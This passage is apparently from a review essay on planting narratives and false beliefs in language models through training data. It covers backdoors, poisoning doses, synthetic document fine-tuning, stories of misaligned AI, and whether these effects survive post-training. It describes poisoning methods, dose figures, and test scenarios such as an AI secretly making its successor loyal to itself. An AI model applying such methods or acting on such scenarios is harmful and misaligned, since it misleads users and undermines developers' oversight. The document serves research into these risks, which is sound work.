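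This result doesn't show how little text a propagandist needs, though it is often cited for that purpose. The trigger was a string that appears almost nowhere else, so no other text taught the model a different response to it. A narrative about a war has to compete with all the other training text about that war. The number of documents needed probably depends on how much other text covers the subject, and it could be far more than 250 for a famous event or perhaps fewer for an obscure one. Making a model produce gibberish is also easier than planting a narrative, because any nonsense counts as success, while a narrative has to affect answers to questions that its author never anticipated.

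Souly and colleagues list more complex behaviours and survival through post-training as open questions. They did test how a different backdoor held up under further pretraining on clean text. This backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, worked almost every time at first. Clean text slowly weakened it, and how quickly depended on how the team had mixed the planted examples into the training data. With one mixture, the backdoor faded faster at first than with another but was stronger after about 3,000 steps. Measuring retention only once could therefore rank two planted effects in the wrong order.

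### How much of a preference survives

Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences before and after SFT, so their results show what fraction survived. They reused three of the product pairs from Zhang and colleagues: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 exchanges that favoured one company, planted 40 and tested the models on the other 20. The table shows how far a dose of 0.1% shifted each model towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

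| Parameters | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after SFT (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The planted text had nearly the same effect on base models of every size, but larger models lost more of the effect in SFT. This is surprising because the larger models had seen more planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a dose of 0.1% the largest saw roughly 52 million planted tokens and the smallest 2.6 million. Both then went through the same SFT.

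The exact figures for the larger models are not very reliable, because with three pairs and 20 test questions each, a shift of 2.6 points is only one or two questions out of 60. The overall decline with size is more believable because it appears across several models.

A larger dose didn't make the preference more durable. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, cutting the dose to a hundredth reduced the shift in the base model from 19.0 points to 11.2, but reduced the shift after SFT only from 2.6 points to 2.3. At four of the five model sizes, the models with the largest dose kept the smallest fraction of their shift, which is the opposite of what the comparison with indoctrinated people predicts.

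In the base models, the amount of planted text seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data, as in the gibberish experiments. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01% of its data, and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on 11 times as much text, but with a similar number of planted tokens (about 284,000, or 0.001%), and shifted by 11.1 points. So a fixed amount of text may be enough to create a simple preference in a base model. But the planted tokens were the same 40 exchanges repeated, and the larger model kept only 1.5 points of its shift after SFT.

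The format of the planted text also mattered. The results in the table come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which resemble the conversations used in SFT. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the text moved the base models almost as much, by 17 to 20 points. After SFT, the smallest model kept 9.0 points of that shift, but there was no measurable effect in the 709-million-parameter model (0.1 points) or the largest (−0.3). The unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer, so a news article would look even less like a chat. In the larger models, the shift that survived SFT with labelled text may have been partly a habit of replying a certain way to anything that looks like a chat, and only partly an opinion about aircraft makers.

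### Stories about how AI behaves

The closest thing to a narrative that anyone has planted in pretraining and followed through post-training is a large set of stories about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether models that read about treacherous AI systems become more treacherous themselves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

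- one on ordinary web text
- one on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of all documents
- one on ordinary text plus negative stories, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and does the wrong thing
- one on ordinary text plus positive stories, in which the AI system does the right thing

The stories made up about 1% of the training tokens. Other language models wrote roughly 7.5 million documents of each kind, as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. Many of these documents also explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative.

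The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what the developers want. The planted stories described something similar to 2,671 of the situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching stories.

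In the situations with matching stories, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, negative stories raised it to 51%, and positive stories lowered it to 9%. In the textbook situations, the positive stories worked equally well, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%, but the negative stories made no difference. The model evidently learned something much more general from the positive stories than from the negative ones.

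Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. They tested the resulting models with several system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with positive stories 9%. This gap of 24.2 points was 68% of the 35.5-point gap between the base models. With other system prompts, 61% to 81% of the gap remained. This is far more than the 14% that survived in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

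### The negative stories that backfired

The team also trained versions that saw the stories only late, either during midtraining or in a short final stage of continued pretraining. The table shows the share of misaligned choices in situations that had matching stories.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
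| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Negative stories throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Negative stories in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Negative stories in the final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Positive stories throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Positive stories in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Positive stories in the final stage only | 1% | 9% |

The model trained on negative stories throughout ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may give a model a clearer representation of it, making it easier for post-training to single out and suppress. They cite earlier work that found something similar with toxic text. The late versions fit this explanation, because the effects of their negative stories did outlast post-training. Perhaps the stories came too late for the model to form a clear enough representation.

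However, this model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply before post-training, at the start of midtraining, even though it was still being trained on negative stories at the same rate. The team has no explanation for the drop. Midtraining also included the models' first multiple-choice practice questions, so the earlier scores may have partly reflected a lack of training on that format.

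The result could also be chance. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team trained each version only once. The reported error margins come from rewording the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team retrained the same model from a different random starting point.

The timing results are clearer for base models than for finished assistants. Base models changed more when the stories came later. After post-training, including positive stories only in the final stage worked about as well as including them throughout, with less than a tenth as much text.

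These experiments don't settle whether early text lasts longer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes giving a model a desired character from the start of pretraining, on the grounds that values learned early may persist more strongly than those learned late. The results for positive stories fit this idea, but the comparison was uneven. The model trained on them throughout kept 68% of the effect, while the late versions kept 51% and 55%, but it was also trained on 11 times as many stories. The negative stories showed the opposite pattern, as the late versions kept 39% and 32% of the effect while the early version's effect reversed. A proper test would plant the same number of stories early in one model's training and late in another's.

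After post-training, Tice and colleagues also trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same, although some earlier research had predicted that they would move back towards those of the base models. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the positive stories offered no consistent protection.

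### Whether post-training swamps the stories

Some alignment researchers doubt that stories about AI matter much in a commercial model. Suppose a base model is equally likely to continue a text as a good AI or a bad one. Many negative stories might make the bad one four times as likely as the good one. But if post-training then multiplies the odds of the good one by a million, the stories hardly matter. Post-training at the leading companies is also far more intensive than in these experiments, and it keeps growing.

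The team's comparison with other models gives this objection some support. With the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the standard 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time, without any planted positive stories. More thorough training can evidently achieve about as much as the stories did. But these models also saw much more pretraining text, so post-training may not be the only cause.

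The usual reply is that post-training examples rarely fit only one character the model could have. A model that is kind and a model that acts kindly only while someone is watching could give the same answers in training, and the pretraining text might decide which one developers get.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and saving money led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model obeyed the charter 90% of the time. Planted text can therefore affect which behavior a model adopts when its post-training is consistent with more than one.

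When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheaper crew won, the model obeyed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. The experiment used an invented setting and mostly one run per condition, but it supports both sides of the argument. Planted text matters while later training is ambiguous, and a small amount of clear contrary training can override its effect on behavior.

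Others worry that planting positive stories could backfire. A more capable model might recognise that millions of similar documents are artificial, conclude that its developers were trying to manipulate it, and come to distrust them. No experimental evidence supports this, and developers could reduce the risk by labelling the stories honestly as training material. But planted text can have the opposite of its expected effect, as the negative stories did, and nobody has explained why.

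### Why the results differ

About two-thirds of the effect of the positive stories survived post-training, compared with about a seventh of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to any one cause.

The dose was higher for the stories, at 1% instead of 0.1%. The model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, roughly 100 times as much planted text as Graf and colleagues' largest model. But changing the dose a hundredfold in their model made almost no difference after SFT, so a larger dose alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

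Variety seems a more promising explanation. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 exchanges about each pair of companies, while Tice and colleagues planted millions of different documents about thousands of situations. A model can nearly memorize 40 exchanges without connecting them to anything else. Varied stories let it learn many associations that support the same conclusion, and post-training might weaken some of them without affecting others. Slocum and colleagues found that variety helped a planted claim spread when they trained finished assistants on it. Testing whether variety also helps a claim last would require planting the same number of tokens with more and less variety during pretraining.

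How closely the planted text matches the test also matters. The positive stories described AI systems making hard choices, and the test measured the same kind of choice. When Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kindly AI companion, the model's choices did not improve in the same way, even with about 880 million tokens of such fiction. The stories about hard choices also lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality test, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. The high retention therefore applies to one kind of decision and may not extend to the model's overall character.

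*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) shows that the measured effect of planted falsehoods can depend heavily on the test. The researchers trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one at least 95.8% of the time. In another test, the researchers used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true statements.

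In a more realistic case, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Afterwards, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. It often repeated the story without the false number. These models had no post-training after the false text, so the experiment can't show whether the narrative would survive post-training. But it suggests that testing only for a planted figure can miss a narrative the model has learned.

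Finally, the experiments differ in whether post-training addressed the planted subject. The safety conversations that Tice and colleagues used were mostly about people misusing AI, with little on AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers, so they left the planted stories largely unchallenged. Post-training did counter the safety backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted, and the backdoor disappeared. The fictional charter lost most of its influence after 164 contrary examples.

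However, a planted effect can also shrink without direct opposition. General training as an assistant weakened the preferences planted in Graf and colleagues' models, though effects broader than a preference between two companies may not weaken in the same way. Contrary examples may still be the quickest way to remove a planted effect.

### Reinforcement learning and the largest models

None of the four main experiments used reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training at the leading companies. Souly and colleagues did no post-training on the models they pretrained, Graf and colleagues used only SFT, and the other two teams used SFT and DPO.

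Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining persisted through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and more strongly in larger models. Planted preferences show the opposite trend with size, which is another reason not to treat backdoors as a guide to narratives.

Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning weakened the effect of their fictional charter. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model midtrained on the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model did. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The team also cites conflicting results. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear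 when a model learns to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found that they can persist through reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't resolve this, because they can't afford to pretrain a model of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs, then check which ones still work when all training is finished. Other researchers could use these backdoors to practise detecting planted behaviour.

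A developer testing narratives could plant accounts of invented places or people, written as ordinary articles. These would suit the test where a backdoor would not, and they would do no harm if the model learned them as fact. The developer could write twenty accounts, plant ten chosen at random, and compare how the finished model treats the planted ten with how it treats the other ten. With this design, the developer would not need to train a second model as a clean baseline.

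## Tests of how deeply a model believes what it was taught

A model may repeat a planted claim but drop it at the first objection, or use it only when asked about it directly. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far a planted claim behaves like knowledge gained in ordinary pretraining. They measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim as true.

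### Documents from an invented world

Most of these tests rely on synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model describes a world in which a false claim is true, then writes thousands of documents that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Researchers then train another model on these documents by next-word prediction. Safety researchers use SDF, for example, to make a model believe something false during a test. It is also a close laboratory equivalent of planting a whole narrative.

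Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta. Each training run mixed the 40,000 invented documents, about 20 million tokens in total, with as many ordinary web pages. The ordinary pages helped to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The team sorted the facts into four classes according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

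| Class | Example of a false fact | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None |
| Before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
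| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Belief usually appeared after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims benefited most from additional documents.

### Using the claim in other tasks

One implanted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use this claim without being asked about it directly, the team had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the team left out ambiguous answers.

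The trained models often used the implanted claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. A model taught the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the documents were in English, but the models gave false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, however, the scripted Chinese news had its strongest effect in Chinese, perhaps because the model was smaller and older.

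These tasks can't establish belief on their own, because a model told in its prompt to accept the claim did about as well. Political opinions may spread less evenly than facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* studied models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

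### Resisting challenges

Claims taught through SDF withstood challenges much better than claims given in a prompt. In one test, researchers warned each model that its training had included something false and told it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This barely reduced belief in the SDF models but greatly reduced it in the prompted ones. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Most SDF models kept their position, and many tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented world. A narrative evidently gives a model material for defending the central claim.

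Belief in egregiously false claims was more fragile. The model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text asserting the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

Longer reasoning did little to expose the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions in its own knowledge. Its belief in the claims stayed roughly the same up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which it mostly repeated itself. In one answer it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted 450°F. The model changed its mind while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious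 claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. The researchers suggest that reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held facts, so a model trained to question them might perform better.

The SDF models might only have been pretending to believe the claims, so the researchers also told a model without SDF training to pretend that the claims were true. It gave the false answers to ordinary questions but was much worse at maintaining them when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. The SDF models' greater resistance to this scrutiny is some evidence that they weren't just pretending.

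Across several model families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as much as smaller ones did. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference in post-training. The two results are compatible, because a larger model could learn a claim more readily and still lose more of it later.

### Signs inside the model

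The team also trained probes on the activations of models answering general-knowledge questions, then used them to check the implanted claims. After SDF, the probes generally classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the claim was egregious. Claims that appeared only in the prompt also passed this test.

A stricter test distinguished the two methods. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, then trained probes to find any consistent difference between falsehoods and truths, including the implanted ones. They tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but classified the most plausible ones as true. They missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

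The model may have believed some of the falsehoods that the probes caught. The machine-written documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and a probe could detect traces of this style rather than disbelief. Implanting true facts in the same way reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supports the finding with a different method. The researchers translated a smaller model's activations into the words they pointed towards, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". An SDF model showed little sign of rejecting the claim it was trained on, but it still registered other false claims as false. In a separate test, however, SDF also made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river.

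### Recognising a fake without rejecting it

A model can learn from documents even when it rates them as artificial. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how machine-generated the training documents looked. It rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers. After training, it rated the documents as more realistic, and on some topics as more realistic than genuine web pages.

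When the team trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before giving it the false documents, it still believed their claims just as strongly. It also made little difference whether the documents cited famous experts, invented ones or nobody. Being able to recognise an untrustworthy source when asked apparently doesn't lead a model to discount that source during training.

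### When the document says the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues then added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little effect on the others. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues took this much further with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences stating that the story was fabricated, then trained Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than Llama 3.3, on them.

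After the model was trained on documents that carried warnings, the share of its answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as after training on the same documents without warnings. Even putting warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent this. The model could understand the warnings, since it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time when the researchers put the documents with warnings in its prompt instead of training on them.

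| Training documents | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same documents, with warnings that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Denial within the sentence itself, as in "did not win" | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The effect appeared in all four models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Labelling the documents as fiction, or saying the claim had a 3% chance of being true, did not prevent it either. Some but not all of the models also learned bad behaviour from training conversations that were marked as examples of it.

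To find out why, the team trained a smaller Qwen model on documents about a supposed eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings that the story was false, and on questions whose answers denied or didn't mention the eruption. The model learned to deny the eruption while predicting the documents as well as a model trained without those questions. A model can therefore fit the text and still treat the claim as false. But when the team removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly returned. Mayne and colleagues conclude that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true, although they don't know why. One possibility is that the story supplies most of the words the model must predict, and a separate warning does little to change them.

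An indication that a statement is false can reverse the illusory truth effect in people, so people and models differ here. An article that reprints a false story under a warning banner might therefore spread the story to models that train on it. An article that says "this did not happen" and explains what did should be safer. Consistent with this, a model trained on Tian and Rizoiu's corrected posts about the Australian bushfires seldom mentioned arson arrests.

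Retracted scientific papers are a possible real-world example, because the article often stays unchanged below a short retraction notice. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases in which models repeated a retracted paper's findings but stated that the paper had been retracted when asked about it. However, the training data may also have included copies made before the retraction.

Models know that Harry Potter is fiction, even though warning labels failed in fine-tuning. Pretraining data contains many texts that discuss the books as books, which may teach the distinction better than a label on each copy would. The researchers also describe an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence as the claim. Belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero. Warning labels alone may therefore be a poor safeguard, but their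 failure in fine-tuning doesn't mean that models can't learn from properly written corrections.

### False versions of familiar facts

Mayne and colleagues' claims were mostly new to the models. *Layer of Truth* reports what happens when continued pretraining contradicts facts that a model already knows. The researchers chose 52 simple facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, and gave each a false alternative, in this case a ball. They wrote both versions in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They measured belief like this:

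belief = log(probability of the true answer) − log(probability of the false answer)

Suppose a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.1. The score is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the score falls to about −0.7, which is negative because the false answer, "ball", is now more probable than "puck".

When 10% of the documents were false, the models chose the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. They chose it 27 to 33% of the time when half were false, and more than 55% of the time at 90% and 100%. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which the detailed results don't support. The share of unclear answers hardly grew, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming uncertain. True documents still prevented most of the switches when they were as common as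 false ones.

The switches often came suddenly after long periods of stability. When training used only false documents, a visible shift began after about 1,000 steps (roughly 100,000 tokens, by the researchers' estimate). Some of this suddenness may come from the method, because a score that falls steadily will still cross zero at a single moment. Sudden switches would still matter for monitoring, since a model's answers could look normal until shortly before they changed.

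The false preference showed most strongly in the later layers, the last stages of the model's computation. Copying activations from an unpoisoned model into one of those layers restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. The correct information came from the unpoisoned model, so this result doesn't show that the poisoned model had retained it. Stronger false preferences were harder to reverse this way.

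This experiment is less like a real update than it might seem. The models were trained only on these facts, and their scores on a test of everyday reasoning dropped sharply. Early in training, they could defend a false answer with a coherent explanation, such as that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the false answer, but their explanations became repetitive. Questions in Russian also produced more unclear answers than questions in English, whereas in the SDF tests false beliefs transferred fully. A small model overtrained on short facts may learn an answer without much of the surrounding knowledge that makes it useful.

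### Stating a claim without believing it

A model can also learn to state a falsehood while its activations still favour the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether the way a false fact is presented makes this more likely. From a Wikipedia page on current events, they chose 12 facts for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on three sets of questions and answers about each one:

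- a true set
- an "instructed" false set, which they produced by telling the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false
- an "immersive" false set, which they produced by describing a world where the outcome was true and what followed from it

They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the questions and answers. Afterwards, they used a probe to measure how much belief in the truth survived:

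surviving belief = (average probe score for true statements − average probe score for false statements) ÷ spread of scores for unrelated statements

A positive score means that the model still ranks the true version higher internally. Both sets taught the models to state the same falsehood, but most models trained on the immersive set scored below zero, so they had adopted the false version internally. Models trained on the instructed set more often still ranked the true version higher.

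For 11 of the 12 facts, the immersive set also led to fewer misaligned answers on unrelated subjects than the instructed set. Among models trained on instructed sets, those that kept more of their belief in the truth tended to give more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, apparently with an outlier about Pluto excluded, and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that asserting something it doesn't believe makes a model more dishonest in general. Twelve facts are too few to prove this, and the two framings also differed in wording.

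A separate experiment on mathematics also supports the idea. As the team made the wrong answers in the training data more obviously wrong, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The data contained nothing harmful apart from the errors.

If the same holds for planted text, a coherent narrative would be harder to notice than a bare falsehood, because a model that absorbed it would show less of the strange behaviour that might prompt its developers to investigate. Inspecting the data might not help. One standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false sets, although it and a second filter caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful examples.

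### Fit with earlier knowledge

Nazi schooling seems to have worked best where antisemitism was already common, and the SDF results look similar at first. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the original model found each false claim compared with the truth. This relative probability predicted how strongly the trained model would believe the claim, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility were much weaker predictors.

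Part of that relationship is automatic, though, because a claim that starts out more probable than others will end up more probable even if training raises them all by the same amount. For some events after the training data ended, the original model already favoured the false version. The better evidence is that egregious claims needed more documents and the model abandoned them more easily under questioning, which differences in starting probability alone don't explain.

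*Layer of Truth* suggests the opposite. Its models shifted most on concrete, common facts and least on specialised ones. But the researchers measured the size of the change in preference, and the preference for a well-known fact can fall further because it starts higher. Neither study trained models equally on claims with different starting points, measured the gains, and then compared how long they lasted.

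The comparison with people is also loose. A claim about an event after a model's training ends fits with what the model already knows mainly because nothing contradicts it, whereas children in antisemitic towns heard the same message at home as at school. The SDF results are better evidence about claims on obscure or recent subjects, where a model has little to unlearn, than about claims that build on an existing prejudice.

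### Concentrated and scattered text

Almost all of these experiments take a model that has already completed pretraining and train it on a lot of text about one subject. In the main SDF experiments, half of the documents supported a single false claim. A campaign on the open web would probably supply a tiny fraction of the pretraining data at most, and its pages would be mixed with text about everything else.

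Concentrated training also leaves unusual traces in a model. When Slocum and colleagues used SDF without mixing in ordinary web pages, they could detect the subject of the implanted claim in the model's activations even while it processed unrelated text. Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the claim. Adding ordinary text reduced these traces, so a narrative scattered through pretraining might be harder to find. It might also connect more gradually with the model's other knowledge, or never become strong enough to matter.

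Even a convincing result applies only to the situations researchers have tested. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs from SDF may still depend on context or reflect a role the model is playing. One example is the model that used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in criticism. Political narratives also usually include values and large systems of connected beliefs, but Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only isolated factual beliefs.

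In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents at an earlier stage. They trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning, the post-training that teaches desired behaviour. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Synthetic text can therefore shape what a model learns later. But the documents were still a separate block of training on one subject, so the result doesn't show whether they would have had the same effect if scattered through pretraining.

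## Whether further training fades, corrects or removes a planted claim

Developers keep training a model long after it has trained on any particular page, so the easiest remedy for a planted claim would be to let it fade during later training. If that fails, they can train the model on the truth or try unlearning, which means training or editing a finished model to remove particular knowledge. How well each remedy seems to work depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

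### The trace of a single document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* follows individual documents through the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. The researchers repeated that stage, 50 billion tokens in all, and inserted documents of their own. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The Allen Institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as the clean baseline. They measured the trace a document left like this:

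trace = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

A document's gain is its average log-probability per token in the new run minus that in the original. The partner is necessary because the new run also made unseen documents more probable. Scientific papers that the model had never been trained on gained 0.042, nearly twice the trace left by papers it had been trained on once.

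At the end of midtraining, a document that the model had trained on once had an average trace of 0.022, which makes each of its tokens about 2% more probable. A document from early in the run left about as strong a trace as one from near the end, despite some 45 billion tokens of other text in between. Someone who looked only at the finished model would therefore conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

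In the checkpoints that the researchers saved during training, each trace jumped when the model was shown the document and shrank afterward. This leads to the opposite conclusion.

| When the model read the document | Peak trace | Share of the peak surviving | Trace at the end (peak × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 updates | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

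Both findings can be true because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls steadily to zero during this stage. An early document makes a large change to the model, but most of it fades over the long training that follows, while a late document makes a small change that has little time to fade. These effects almost cancel out only because of this schedule. With a different one, early and late documents could have left quite different traces.

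Across all positions, 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 (25 to 34 billion tokens). The true percentages are somewhat lower, because the first checkpoint after each insertion came about 500 updates late on average and missed the real peak. Post-training then removed only about a tenth of the average remaining trace, even though it included reinforcement learning.

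This is good evidence that a model gradually loses what it took from one document, but such a trace isn't a belief. A document can become more probable just because the model has picked up its wording. When the researchers trained a model on the source files of papers and measured the trace on text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers, only about 35% of it carried over. A model that had learned the content of a paper should have been less sensitive to the file format. A campaign would also supply many pages on one subject rather than a single page seen once. The trace grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, but that result doesn't show how fast it fades.

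### Further training that leaves the subject out

Tian and Rizoiu measured a model's answers and found that the planted claims did not fade with further training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on false capitals for 11 countries, using 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones about each country. They then trained it for another 2,048 updates on geography statements that left those countries out. Before this extra training, the model's answer began with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. Afterwards it did so on 146, and the number rose in all three runs.

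The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the extra training reinforced the false claims. That training consisted of short geography statements, which may have made the model more likely to begin an answer with a place name. The model still gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 151 of 165 cases, so the planted claim had at least survived. Results were similar in larger models trained on fresh background text, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still giving the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in all 12.

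These results are compatible with the fading traces in OLMo 2. At this dose, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens in the Qwen experiments, whereas each OLMo document appeared once among billions of tokens. A strong preference for an answer can also weaken a good deal before the model's answer changes.

Unrelated training may not consistently strengthen or weaken what was planted. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small models on lists of numbers written by a model that prefers owls. Such lists can pass on the preference without mentioning owls. Xu then gave copies of the trained model three different kinds of further training. The same stored difference lowered the preference for owls in one, raised it by an equal amount in another and had almost no effect in the third. Xu designed these three continuations to have different effects,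 but the effect also varied across 42 ordinary ones, where it was positive in 29 and negative in 13. The further training lasted only 8 to 16 updates, so it is unclear whether such swings would matter over a full training run.

### Training on the truth

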